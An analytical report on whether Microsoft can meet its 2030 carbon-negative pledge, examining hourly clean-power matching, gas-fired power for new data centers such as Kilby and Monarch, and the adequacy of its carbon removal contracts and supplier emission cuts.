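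The choice affects other people in Virginia. The Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020 gave Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, the goal of supplying only carbon-free electricity by 2045. Solar contracts in Texas don't help Dominion meet demand in Virginia on a winter evening. If large customers don't arrange clean power for those hours, Dominion has to arrange it or run gas plants for longer.

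Microsoft could answer that Virginia is a poor place to spend more on clean energy. If the same money would displace more coal in another state or country, spending it in Virginia could leave total emissions higher.

### Whether hourly matching cuts more carbon

Researchers have tested this with models that simulate which power plants investors build and how the plants run. A Princeton team led by Qingyu Xu compared several buying strategies on US grids in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (*Joule*, 2024). In the simulations, annual matching had little long-run effect on emissions because buyers contracted with the cheapest wind and solar projects, and developers would have built most of that capacity anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions substantially because it pushed buyers toward storage and plants that can run at any time, but it cost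 considerably more.

Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown of the Technical University of Berlin found a similar trade-off in a model of the European grid. Buyers could cover 90% to 95% of their use hour by hour for a small premium over annual matching. Most of the extra cost came from covering the last few percent, because equipment that a buyer needs only a few times a year, as on the three cloudy days in the earlier example, costs nearly as much as equipment it uses every night.

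These findings cast doubt on Microsoft's headline claim. Microsoft's money may be "critical" to each individual project, but in the Princeton model, another buyer or the ordinary power market would have supported a similar project somewhere on the same grid. If so, Microsoft's contracts affected who financed solar power more than how much was built.

The models assume that investors build whatever is profitable, but real projects wait years for permits and grid connections, and some fail to find a lender. A creditworthy buyer can therefore make more difference than the models estimate. Annual matching also has more effect when governments withdraw support for renewables, as the US federal government has, because fewer projects would go ahead without a corporate contract.

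Opponents of strict hourly rules also argue that they reward buyers for matching their own demand rather than for cutting the most carbon. Suppose a company can spend the same sum on 1,000 megawatt-hours of solar power on a distant, coal-heavy grid, where each saves 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or on 600 megawatt-hours that match its own demand on a local, gas-heavy grid, where each saves 0.4. The distant project saves 800 tonnes and the local one 240, but a buyer following an hourly rule would choose the local one. This is a good argument for letting companies buy clean power where it displaces the most carbon. It is a weaker defense of Microsoft's record, because the company's largest gap is in Asia, on the dirtiest grids it uses.

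Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2021. Reccessary cites International Renewable Energy Agency data showing that solar power with storage has become much cheaper in sunny markets, which helps more in Arizona or Texas than in Dublin.

Taken together, the studies support a target between the two rules. An hourly target of around 90% would probably capture most of the benefit at a modest cost, and Microsoft could adopt one without conceding that 100% was ever practical. If the company does revise its goal, it could defensibly lower the hourly percentage and keep the 2030 date. Returning to annual matching alone would defeat most of the goal's purpose.

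### New rules for counting electricity

The choice may not remain entirely voluntary. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose Scope 2 rules Microsoft follows, has been revising them, and in October 2025 it opened a public consultation on tightening market-based accounting. Under the proposal, a company could count clean power only against electricity it used in the same hour, and only if the plant was in a region from which the power could plausibly reach the company. The proposal included exemptions for smaller companies and allowed estimates where hourly data were missing. The Protocol also asked whether existing contracts should keep their present treatment, and it planned to publish the final standard in 2027.

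Large buyers disagreed about the approach well before the consultation. Google favored hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta backed crediting companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the projects are.

For Microsoft, the effect would be greatest in North America. The company doesn't publish an hourly score, but its location-based figure gives an idea of what is at stake:

| Share of North American use covered hour by hour | Market-based emissions there | Increase in Microsoft's fiscal 2025 total |
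|---|---|---|
| As reported, with annual matching | 0.001 million tonnes | none |
| 80% | 1.3 million tonnes | 6% |
| 50%, as in the solar example | 3.1 million tonnes | 15% |

These figures are rough because the grid is often dirtiest in the hours without clean power. Protecting existing contracts would also reduce the effect of the change, perhaps for a long time, because power purchase agreements often last 15 to 20 years.

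The revision could therefore matter more to the 2030 pledge than what happens to the hourly goal. Microsoft promised to bring its Scope 2 emissions near zero by the market-based method, and in North America it has already done so under the present rules. If the Protocol adopts hourly matching and the change takes effect in time, Microsoft would have to buy clean power for the nights as well, or measure progress toward its target by its own rules, as it already does for part of Scope 3.

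## What gas-fired power for new data centers would add

In 2026, Microsoft made plans with three developers for gas plants that would directly supply its new data centers. If all three projects ran at 90% of capacity, they would generate about 39 million megawatt-hours a year, slightly more electricity than Microsoft used worldwide in fiscal 2025.

### The three projects

The largest is Project Kilby, in Reeves County, West Texas. On 22 June, Chevron (2026) announced that a wholly owned subsidiary would develop a gas plant of about 2.67 gigawatts beside a data center that Microsoft will run. Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plant would have no grid connection at first.

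As of June, Chevron had not started construction and expected to make its final investment decision by the end of the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026). No decision appears to be public as of early December. The first power is due in 2028, although Fortune (2026) reported in April that it could come as early as late 2027. Building in Texas has also become less certain because Governor Greg Abbott has announced a pause in data center approvals, according to an August report in Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the pause affects Kilby.

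Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, and not Microsoft, would own the land, gas plant, buildings and servers at the Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Nscale (2026) announced in March that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts of AI computing. According to measuredai's *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, the letter is non-binding, so Microsoft can still withdraw. Nscale plans for the whole campus to reach 8 gigawatts by 2031, and Trellis mistakenly describes Microsoft as having contracted for that full amount.

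An Nscale subsidiary applied for the plant's air permit on 20 April. If the state issues a draft permit, it must then allow 30 days for public comment (Ross, 2026, *3 buildings, nearly 1,000 natural gas, diesel engines*). A preliminary state review found that the plant can meet air-quality rules, according to Meadows (2026, *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*). In late November, West Virginia DEP's *NSR Permit Applications* still listed the project as a current application. Work on the site has gone ahead anyway, and in September crews were nearly ready to start on the buildings (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*).

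The third project is in Abilene, Texas, where Microsoft is leasing a data center from the developer Crusoe. Stand.earth's *‘160% data center carbon footprint increase,’ research finds* (2026) found plans for gas turbines in the site's air permit applications and estimated the emissions of all three projects.

| | Kilby | Monarch, first phase | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas capacity | 2.67 GW | 2.16 GW | 0.9 GW (Microsoft's share) |
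| Developer of the site's power | Chevron | Nscale | Crusoe |
| Microsoft's commitment | 20-year power contract | Non-binding letter of intent | Lease |
| Approval | Investment decision due by end of 2026 | State air permit pending | Air permit applications filed |
| Stand.earth's estimate of yearly emissions | 8.3 million tonnes, at 2.5 GW | 4.3 million tonnes, for 1.35 GW | 2.9 million tonnes |

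Adjusting the Kilby estimate to the plant's current size brings the total to about 16 million tonnes a year. Microsoft reported 20.3 million for its entire business and supply chain in fiscal 2025.

Critics also object to gas power at other Microsoft sites. In Stand.earth's announcement of its May letter, Steph Gans described the planned data center in Person County as "powered by methane", and Jeremy Fisher criticized the use of gas at Microsoft's new data center in Wisconsin.

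### Checking the 44%

Fast Company's *One Microsoft data center in West Virginia could raise the company’s emissions* (2026) reported that Monarch could increase Microsoft's emissions by 44%. The figure comes from Stand.earth's *Microsoft’s annual pollution to skyrocket 44% from single off-grid gas-powered project* (2026), which assumes that Microsoft's 1.35 gigawatts run at 90% of capacity on engines with an efficiency of 44.7%. At that efficiency, each megawatt-hour produces about 0.405 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

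1,350 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 10.6 million MWh

10.6 million MWh × 0.405 tonnes per MWh ≈ 4.3 million tonnes

The tonnage is plausible, but the 44% increase doesn't apply to the whole company, although Stand.earth's headline and Fast Company both used it that way. In April, Stand.earth called the same 44% an increase in Microsoft's "data center pollution". Its totals for the three projects imply a starting point of about 9.7 million tonnes, but it doesn't say which year that represents. The closest match in Microsoft's accounts is its location-based Scope 2 emissions of about 10 million tonnes for fiscal 2024, the latest year available at the time.

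The 4.3 million tonnes from this one site would add 21% to the company's reported total for fiscal 2025. Michael Thomas of Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects, estimated the rise in data center emissions at 40%, according to KUOW. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Stand.earth built on Thomas's method.

Both the 90% and the 1.35 gigawatts are uncertain. The 1.35 gigawatts covers only computing, and a data center also needs power for cooling and other equipment. According to measuredai, Microsoft's share is all the computing Nscale is selling in the first phase, and the site's peak demand would be about 1.8 gigawatts. The permit application covers a higher maximum, with 864 engines running for 8,725 of the year's 8,760 hours.

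| Assumption for Monarch | Electricity (million MWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Share of Microsoft's fiscal 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 GW at 60% | 7.1 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 1.35 GW at 90% (Stand.earth) | 10.6 | 4.3 | 21% |
| 1.8 GW at 90% | 14.2 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Maximum in the permit application | 18.8 | 10.0 | 49% |

The last row is a legal ceiling that the site should never reach, since some of the engines Nscale is installing are spares. The conversion assumes that the application's 11 million tons are US short tons, as is usual in American air permits. The result is 0.53 tonnes per megawatt-hour, well above Stand.earth's rate. Part of the difference may be unburned methane from the engines, which the permit figure should include because that figure is in carbon dioxide equivalent.

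Stand.earth counts only the carbon dioxide from burning the gas, so it also leaves out methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it remains in the air. If 1% of Monarch's gas leaked on the way to the plant, it would add roughly 0.45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or about 10%, measured over the usual 100 years. Measured over 20 years, the same leak would add about 30%. Stand.earth's estimate is therefore probably too low per megawatt-hour, though it could be too high overall if the servers are idle more often than Stand.earth assumes.

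### Where the emissions would appear

Stand.earth describes the projects as an expansion of Microsoft's "direct fossil fuel burning capacity", but Microsoft would not own the Chevron or Nscale plants. Who runs the power plant and the data center determines where the emissions go in its accounts:

| Arrangement | Project | Emissions from burning the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft runs the power plant | Neither Kilby nor Monarch | Scope 1 |
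| Another company runs the power plant, and Microsoft runs the data center | Kilby | Scope 2 |
| Another company runs both and sells Microsoft the computing | Monarch, as announced | Scope 3 |

Microsoft would count leaks on the way to Kilby under Scope 3.

At 90% of capacity, the Kilby plant would generate 21 million megawatt-hours a year, and Chevron's turbines there would emit nearly 9 million tonnes. Under present rules, Microsoft could probably cover that electricity with certificates from wind and solar farms elsewhere in the United States and report close to zero emissions from it by the market-based method, which produces the headline figure. The location-based figure would still include the plant's emissions.

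The certificates would take up more than a quarter of the expected output of Microsoft's full 40-gigawatt renewable portfolio. Alistair Speirs, who manages infrastructure for Azure, has already said that annual matching may be hard to repeat every year (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Microsoft's climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI*). Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposed revision, power from off-site wind farms would not count while Kilby had no grid connection, because it could not reach the site.

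Microsoft would find it harder to cancel Monarch's emissions in its accounts, because certificates apply to purchased electricity, whereas Nscale would burn the gas itself and sell computing. Under the Protocol, Microsoft should therefore count all of these emissions in its Scope 3, although it might credit renewable power against them under its own criteria, as it does for consoles. Without such a credit, Stand.earth's figure of 4.3 million tonnes would take up about 70% of the 6.2 million tonnes that Microsoft's 2030 target allows for all of Scope 3.

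The letter of intent also provides for a long-term data center lease. If Microsoft leased the building and ran the data center itself, the emissions would probably move to Scope 2, where certificates could cover them even though Nscale's engines would burn just as much gas.

None of these emissions are in the fiscal 2025 accounts, which closed more than eight months before Microsoft and Nscale announced their deal. Companies record emissions from burning fuel in the year they occur, so Monarch would first appear in the fiscal 2028 accounts if it starts in late 2027. If Microsoft publishes those accounts about a year after the period they cover, as it did last time, Monarch's emissions would become public in mid-2029, around the start of the year in which Microsoft has promised to be carbon negative.

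### Why Microsoft turned to gas

According to Axios, Microsoft cited reliability, speed and the limits of the grid when asked about the projects in Texas and West Virginia, and said it was exploring ways to mitigate the emissions. Its reasons are substantial, since a new data center can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, by measuredai's estimate. Monarch's previous owner ordered its engines in January 2026, and Nscale aims to deliver the first computing less than two years later.

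Gas plants can also run at night and in still weather. Trellis cites a Rabobank analysis in which nearly 80% of planned power projects on or next to data center campuses use gas. Benjamin Baker, an infrastructure investor, told Trellis that on-site power has to be available around the clock and "is probably going to be gas".

The speed argument is weaker for Kilby, where construction had not begun by June and the first power is due in 2028. Microsoft mainly avoids the wait for a grid connection there. The company might also have used the time to arrange some solar and battery power at the site, since that part of Texas has plenty of sun and land.

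Building off the grid fits the Community-First plan's promise to protect other customers from higher electricity prices. West Virginia law also bars developers from charging customers outside the site for power equipment that serves only the data center. Stand.earth argues that bills could still rise, because more demand for gas pushes up its price. Neighbors would also breathe the exhaust. According to the state's review, Monarch could emit about 619 short tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, nearly half of it formaldehyde. Nick Preservati, who directs the state's energy office, replied that existing power plants emit similar amounts or more.

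Supporters of gas in West Texas could add that oil companies there burn off gas they have no way to sell. Generating power with that gas would add little carbon dioxide, since it would have been burned anyway. But a plant that has to run day and night for 20 years needs a steady supply, so Kilby would probably also burn gas that Chevron could have sold elsewhere.

Another company might eventually have taken Monarch or Chevron's Texas plant if Microsoft had not. Amazon, Meta and the computing company Fluidstack reportedly looked at Monarch before Nscale bought it, though none of them signed a deal. Chevron had also talked to several possible customers for its plant. But if Microsoft's long-term contracts are as "critical" to new wind and solar farms as the company says, a 20-year contract is probably just as important to a gas plant.

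Microsoft's internal carbon fee of $15 a tonne would come to about $65 million a year on Monarch's 4.3 million tonnes. The servers alone would cost Nscale roughly $50 billion, measuredai estimates, and Nscale expects to recover that from Microsoft's payments for computing.

### Carbon capture

Nscale is exploring carbon capture at Monarch, but the decision depends on what customers demand and whether it makes economic sense, according to Latitude Media. Microsoft is the customer for the whole first phase, so it could make capture a condition of the binding contract, though nothing public suggests that it has.

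Carbon capture would be difficult to add later because it needs its own pipelines and Monarch's exhaust would leave through about 240 groups of small stacks, rather than the few large ones at a conventional gas plant. The site's first developer announced it in 2023 as a hydrogen-powered campus with carbon storage, but Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus* notes that the relaunch in January 2026 mentioned neither. Measuredai found that Nscale's current plan for storing carbon has no tonnage, timeline or operator.

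Microsoft has not announced a date for replacing the gas at either site. If Kilby starts in 2028, its contract will run to about 2048. A later grid connection could let Microsoft use the turbines less, though it might still have to pay Chevron to keep them available.

### The cleaner contracts

Microsoft has also signed contracts for power from clean sources that can run around the clock or store some of their output for the night. Most of these contracts are much smaller than the gas projects.

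| Project | Source | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Nuclear | 835 MW | 2027, by the target its owner set in 2025 |
| We Energies, Wisconsin | Solar and batteries | 1,200 MW | From December 2028 |
| Helion, Washington state | Fusion | At least 50 MW | 2028 target |
| Te Huka 3, New Zealand | Geothermal | 51 MW | Running since 2024 |

Helion's date is the least certain, because nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant. Crane is by far the largest source of steady power on the list. Its 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year would be about a sixth of what the three gas projects could generate.

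These contracts show that Microsoft is willing to pay for clean power that doesn't depend on the weather. They also weaken the claim that gas is the only source available this decade, since the dates for Crane and Wisconsin are close to those for Monarch and Kilby. But Microsoft can't simply replace the gas with this kind of power, because Crane is a single reactor that its owner is restarting, and very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

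Solar power is easier to add, but replacing all of Kilby's electricity would take about 8 gigawatts of panels, assuming that panels in West Texas produced 30% of their maximum output on average. At six acres per megawatt, they would cover 48,000 acres, compared with 2,000 for the data center site. Supplying the same power through a twelve-hour night would require about 29,000 megawatt-hours of battery storage.

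A mixture of solar and gas would be more practical. Four gigawatts of solar, with enough batteries to use all its output, would halve the gas Kilby burned and leave the turbines for nights and bad weather. This would cost more at first but save fuel for decades. It would be harder in West Virginia, which has less sun and open land. Latitude Media reports that there are no plans to develop clean energy at Monarch.

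### Would the grid have been any cleaner?

Not all of the emissions from these plants are additional if the same data centers would otherwise have used power from a grid that also burns gas. Stand.earth compared the locations of Microsoft's data centers with the power plants in each state and found that most of the data centers are in states that rely heavily on fossil fuels.

That measure is rough because a count of data centers gives a small site the same weight as Boydton, and because power crosses state lines, so a state's plants may not supply the data centers there. Microsoft's location-based accounts are better evidence because they weight each grid by the electricity used. In North America they average 0.30 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about a quarter less than Stand.earth's rate for Monarch. At that average, 10.6 million megawatt-hours, the amount for Monarch, would cause 3.2 million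 tonnes of emissions, about 1.1 million less than at Stand.earth's rate.

The real saving might have been smaller at first. When a large new customer joins a grid, the operator often meets the extra demand by running gas or coal plants harder, because the wind and solar farms are already producing all they can. In the first few years, a data center on the grid could add nearly as much carbon dioxide as one with its own gas engines, or more if the extra power came from coal.

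The difference should grow over time. A data center on the grid gets cleaner power whenever a utility closes a coal plant or a developer adds a wind farm, and Microsoft can speed this up with its contracts. An off-grid gas plant would emit about as much per megawatt-hour in its last year as in its first, unless its owner added carbon capture or another source of power.

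## Whether Microsoft can still be carbon negative by 2030

Microsoft could still report itself carbon negative in fiscal 2030, but probably only by buying far more carbon removal than it planned. The plan behind the pledge requires Microsoft to cut its Scope 3 emissions by more than half, which it is very unlikely to do. The removal it has under contract would roughly cover the emissions remaining under that plan, but less than a third of its current emissions.

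### The arithmetic for 2030

Scope 3 emissions were 12.31 million tonnes in fiscal 2020, so the target lies below 6.15 million. In fiscal 2025 they were 17.41 million, according to Microsoft's fact sheet. They therefore have to fall by

1 − (6.15 ÷ 17.41) ≈ 65%

in five years, or about 19% every year. In fiscal 2025 they rose by 10%. Fiscal 2026 has already ended, and Microsoft was building faster than ever that year. Even if Scope 3 emissions held steady, they would now have to fall by 23% in each of the four years that remain.

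To be carbon negative, Microsoft has to remove slightly more carbon than it emits in the year. The last row of the table assumes that emissions keep growing at 9.5% a year, their average rate since fiscal 2020.

| What happens to emissions | Removal needed in fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|
| Scope 3 halves from its 2020 level, and Scope 2 falls to near zero | 6.3 million tonnes |
| Scope 3 stays at its fiscal 2025 level, and Scope 2 falls to near zero | 17.6 million |
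| All emissions stay at their fiscal 2025 level | 20.3 million |
| All emissions grow by 9.5% a year | 32.0 million |

The outcome could be worse than the last row shows. Emissions rose by 25% in the latest year, and the planned gas plants could add several million tonnes by 2030, depending on how Microsoft accounts for them. The company would also need a similar amount of removal every year after 2030, because it describes carbon negative as a goal that "starts in 2030".

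### How much removal Microsoft has bought

That phrase comes from Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026), which lists the removal contracts the company signed between July 2023 and 20 January 2026. Those contracts total 78.3 million tonnes, and earlier purchases of roughly 8 million bring the total to about 86 million. This total excludes a framework agreement with the developer Rubicon Carbon for "up to 18 million" tonnes from new forests, presumably because Rubicon has not committed to a fixed amount.

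Microsoft can't use most of the carbon removal it has contracted in 2030, because the contracts run for as long as 30 years. Microsoft's 2026 report says that the projects it added in 2025 should deliver more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, an average of 1.5 million a year. But many of the contracts are much shorter than 30 years, and dividing each one's total by its own length gives about 3.3 million tonnes in a year when all of them are delivering.

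The same calculation for every contract of five years or more on the January list gives about 5.8 million tonnes a year. Forests and soil would supply 3.1 million of that, and engineered methods most of the rest. Rubicon could add about 1 million more. This assumes every project is running in 2030 and delivers at an even pace. That is optimistic, because young trees take up little carbon in their first years.

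Microsoft planned to use almost 6 million removal credits in 2030, according to its 2025 report, cited in Trellis' *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases*. Trellis estimated that the company would then have about 70 million contracted credits left, enough for a decade at that rate. But a credit for carbon that a forest will take up in 2045 can't cover emissions in 2030. The contracts would cover about 29% of Microsoft's 2030 emissions if those stay at 20.3 million tonnes, and 18% if they grow to 32 million.

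Microsoft has used very little carbon removal so far. Trellis found, in disclosures that California law requires, that the company retired about 600,000 credits a year in 2023 and 2024. Neither the total delivered nor the amount due before 2030 appears to be public. The amount due before 2030 is probably small, because Brian Marrs, who runs the company's removal purchases, told Trellis in 2025 that suppliers would deliver nearly all of that fiscal year's purchases between 2030 and 2050. The contracts on the January list that deliver within a single year total only 1.5 million tonnes.

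Microsoft has also become less open about its carbon removal. Its 2025 fact sheet gave the total removal it had contracted, but the 2026 edition has no table on removal.

### Why a contracted tonne is not a removed tonne

In these contracts, Microsoft promises to buy credits once a project has removed carbon from the air and an outside body has verified the removal. It often signs two to five years before a project starts operating, so that the developer can use the contract to raise money. Some developers still fail to raise the money or build the plant, and the contract ends. In other cases, the two sides agree to change the amount.

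Microsoft has lost little of its contracted carbon removal so far. According to its 2025 report, it contracted nearly 22 million tonnes in fiscal 2024, and 21.3 million of that was still active in January 2026. But many of the largest projects had not yet been built, so larger losses could still come.

Measurement is another source of doubt, especially for soil and forests. A power station can meter the carbon dioxide it pumps underground. Indigo, which pays farmers to change how they farm, instead combines soil samples with modeling and outside verification, according to Changemakr Asia's *What Microsoft learned from purchasing millions of carbon removal credits*. Mombak, which replants forest in Brazil, surveys its trees with drones.

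Not every delivered credit will count toward the 2030 goal, because Microsoft also buys carbon removal for its 2050 pledge on historical emissions and can't properly use the same credit for both.

### Forests and engineered removal

Microsoft sorts its contracts by how long the carbon should stay out of the air.

| Type of removal | Expected storage | Contracted volume | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
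| Forests and soil | Under 100 years | 46.3 million tonnes | 59% |
| Biochar (charcoal made from plant waste) | Hundreds of years, up to 1,000 | 1.6 million | 2% |
| Engineered removal, with storage underground or in minerals | Thousands of years | 30.4 million | 39% |

Storing carbon in forests is cheap, but a fire, a disease or a new owner can put the carbon back into the air. This is why Microsoft places even forest contracts of 100 years or more in the lowest category. Much of the carbon dioxide from a gas turbine stays in the air for centuries, so a forest that stores the same amount for 50 years only partly makes up for it.

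About four-fifths of the engineered volume comes from facilities that burn or process wood, crop residues or waste, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Plants took that carbon from the air as they grew, so storing it removes it from the atmosphere. Ørsted, a Danish energy company, is adding capture equipment to a power station near Copenhagen for one such contract. Machines that filter carbon dioxide directly from the air account for only 0.8 million tonnes on the list.

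In April 2026, forest-type credits cost about $14 a tonne and biochar credits $155, according to S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026). Microsoft's internal carbon fee of $15 a tonne would therefore cover the full price of a forest credit, but only a tenth of the price of a biochar credit.

If emissions stay at 20.3 million tonnes, Microsoft will need 14 million tonnes more removal in 2030 than it planned. At the April prices, that would cost about $200 million a year from forests or $2.2 billion from biochar. The company can afford either. It spent $41 billion in the three months to June 2026, mostly on AI and data centers (Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft Ups Investment in Polluting AI, but Cuts Down Carbon Removal*).

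Supply is the harder problem. If a growing forest takes up 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare each year, removing 14 million tonnes in a year would take 1.4 million hectares, about the area of Connecticut, and the trees would already have to be planted. Engineered removal is even scarcer. The second-largest buyer, a coalition of companies called Frontier, has bought about 1.8 million tonnes in total, and Microsoft would need nearly eight times that in a single year.

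Microsoft is also looking at using waste heat from data centers to run machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air. It reports that early studies suggest each megawatt of heat could help remove up to 5,000 tonnes a year. Covering the 14 million tonnes would take at least 2,800 megawatts of heat, about two-thirds of the average power Microsoft used in fiscal 2025. The method may become useful in the 2030s, but it is too far from commercial use to help much by 2030.

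### The slowdown in 2026

In early April 2026, Microsoft employees began telling carbon removal developers that the company was pausing purchases. In one case the employees gave financial reasons, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that at least three developers learned Microsoft was shelving contracts under negotiation, and that another was advised to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to end it.

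Nakagawa replied on 14 April that the program had not ended. She told S&P Global that Microsoft might "adjust the pace or volume" of its purchases, and called this a disciplined approach that did not change the company's ambition. She did not say whether there had been a pause.

Purchases since then suggest a sharp slowdown, though Microsoft has not stopped buying. It announced another deal soon after the first reports, according to Facilities Dive. In June it agreed to buy about 37,000 tonnes from Alt Carbon, an Indian company that spreads crushed rock on fields, where it reacts with carbon dioxide. *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026) calls the deal symbolic. ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* reports that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 8.55 million tonnes of purchases up to mid-July, about 80% less than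 in the same period of 2025.

The 80% fall is measured against an exceptional year, since it implies that Microsoft bought about 43 million tonnes of carbon removal in the same months of 2025. The 8.55 million tonnes is still more than the roughly 5 million it bought in all of 2023, although it includes deals from before April. According to Yildirim, Microsoft told Bloomberg that removal was only one of its strategies and that the change did not alter its ambition.

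Trellis offers a reasonable explanation for the slowdown, that Microsoft already has enough credits for its plan, but the numbers above support this only if emissions fall to about 6 million tonnes. If Microsoft expected to miss its Scope 3 target and still meant to be carbon negative, it would have had to keep buying credits. The slowdown therefore suggests that Microsoft still expects a very steep cut in emissions, intends to buy cheap credits later, or has become less committed to the 2030 date, though the public evidence doesn't show which.

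The target year begins on 1 July 2029, and engineered removal projects often take two to five years after signing to start operating. Microsoft therefore has to sign most of its engineered removal contracts for 2030 by the middle of 2027.

The slowdown matters to the rest of the market because there is hardly another large buyer. BloombergNEF estimates that Microsoft made 96% of all carbon removal purchases in 2025, a figure the Miami Herald reprints. ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* gives an estimate of about 90% from the data platform CDR.fyi. Ben Rubin of the Carbon Business Council, an industry group, told S&P Global that the market no longer depended on a handful of large buyers, but that is hard to reconcile with either estimate.

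Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, another industry group, argued more convincingly in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that Microsoft had already committed to tens of millions of tons of carbon removal, much of it undelivered. She said those deals would support projects for several years. Developers with signed contracts can keep building, but those that were still negotiating may have no other customer.

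Other companies have begun to buy more. In June, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future removal credits (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At the biochar price, that would buy about 6 million tonnes, while Microsoft's purchases fell by 34 million.

### Cutting emissions from suppliers and construction

Microsoft would depend less on carbon removal if it could cut its Scope 3 emissions. The main obstacle is capital goods, which accounted for 9.04 million tonnes in fiscal 2025. That is almost 50% more than the target for all of Scope 3, so Microsoft would miss the target even if emissions from every other category fell to zero.

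Clean electricity for suppliers is probably the most effective tool, since making chips takes a lot of power. Microsoft's Supplier Code of Conduct requires selected large suppliers to move to 100% carbon-free electricity for what they sell to the company, according to Microsoft's 2025 report. Smaller suppliers can buy clean power through programs Microsoft has set up with specialist firms.

Microsoft has published few results. The number of switches to carbon-free electricity at factories that make its devices rose tenfold in fiscal 2024, but the report's summary doesn't give the starting number, and devices are a small part of the footprint. For chips, Microsoft has described its lobbying and supplier programs but hasn't given a measured cut in emissions. A few companies in Asia make most of the chips and hardware, and many of them have trouble buying clean power locally. In South Korea,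 where several of the largest chip suppliers are based, Microsoft has pressed the government to speed up new transmission lines, which may take most of the decade to build.

The measured savings are mostly in smaller categories:

| Measure | Saving | Share of fiscal 2025 Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative fuels for freight, fiscal 2025 | Over 70,000 tonnes | 0.4% |
| Lighter pallets, better packing and electric vehicles for devices | 2,200 tonnes | 0.01% |
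| Energy efficiency at 20 device manufacturers | 5,000 megawatt-hours, or about 3,000 tonnes | 0.02% |

The last conversion uses the average emissions rate of the Asian grids that supply Microsoft. An aviation fuel deal with United Airlines and the freight company DSV should save about another 100,000 tonnes. These savings help, but Scope 3 emissions rose by 1.6 million tonnes in fiscal 2025, about 20 times the savings in the table.

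Microsoft says its multi-story data centers have 15% to 25% less embodied carbon than its standard design. The timber frames described earlier save more in the structure, and green steel could save more still. These savings apply to particular designs or materials, and Microsoft hasn't published the average embodied carbon of the data centers it completes each year, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical building has become cleaner. It also hasn't published how much of its steel or concrete is low-carbon.

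Emissions per building would still have to fall faster than construction grows. Suppose Microsoft buys twice as many servers and buildings in fiscal 2030 as it did in fiscal 2025. To bring emissions from capital goods down to even 3 million tonnes, it would have to cut the emissions from each server and building by 83%. No published result comes close except the 95% cut that Microsoft's steel supplier promises, which applies only to steel.

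### What outsiders make of the target

Trellis gives the most favorable outside assessment. It concluded in April that the math behind the goal "roughly" worked if Microsoft limited the growth in data center emissions. It noted that the company's own path required total emissions to more than halve by 2030. Three months later, the fiscal 2025 accounts showed total emissions 25% higher, so the condition already looked much harder to meet.

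Trellis also cited a Stand.earth estimate that three gas-powered data center projects would more than double the company's emissions. Stand.earth's own figure, a 160% rise, applies only to Microsoft's data centers, and the company might be able to cancel some of those emissions in its accounts. In 2025, before the year with the largest increase in emissions, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Microsoft Inks Record Carbon Removal Deals as Emissions Rise* judged that AI had made the climate targets harder to meet "by a lot".

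Microsoft's commitment with the Science Based Targets initiative has expired. That is little evidence of whether the 2030 goal is achievable, but it means the company is not accountable to the best-known outside standard.

Meta has the same problem. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was reconsidering its goal because of rising emissions from AI. Microsoft still officially says its own target is feasible.

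### How Microsoft could still do it

The best argument that Microsoft can still be carbon negative by 2030 is that the pledge covers only emissions in the target year. Emissions from capital goods count in the year of purchase, so they would fall almost at once if the AI building boom slowed before July 2029.

Cleaner electricity at suppliers could also lower Microsoft's reported emissions quickly, because Microsoft calculates part of its Scope 3 emissions from what its suppliers report. When a chipmaker signs clean-power contracts, for example, Microsoft's total should fall. The table shows how much these changes could reduce reported emissions, in millions of tonnes. The figures are based on a rough guess that electricity causes half of the emissions from capital goods and other purchases.

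| Step | Capital goods | Other purchased goods and services | Rest of Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| All suppliers use carbon-free electricity | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft also builds half as much as in fiscal 2025 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Everything else also halves | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Even then, Scope 3 emissions would end slightly above the target. Cutting construction further or using better materials could close the gap, so the target is physically possible. But Microsoft plans to spend more on data centers, and halving construction from its fiscal 2025 level would reverse the strategy on which it has staked much of its future.

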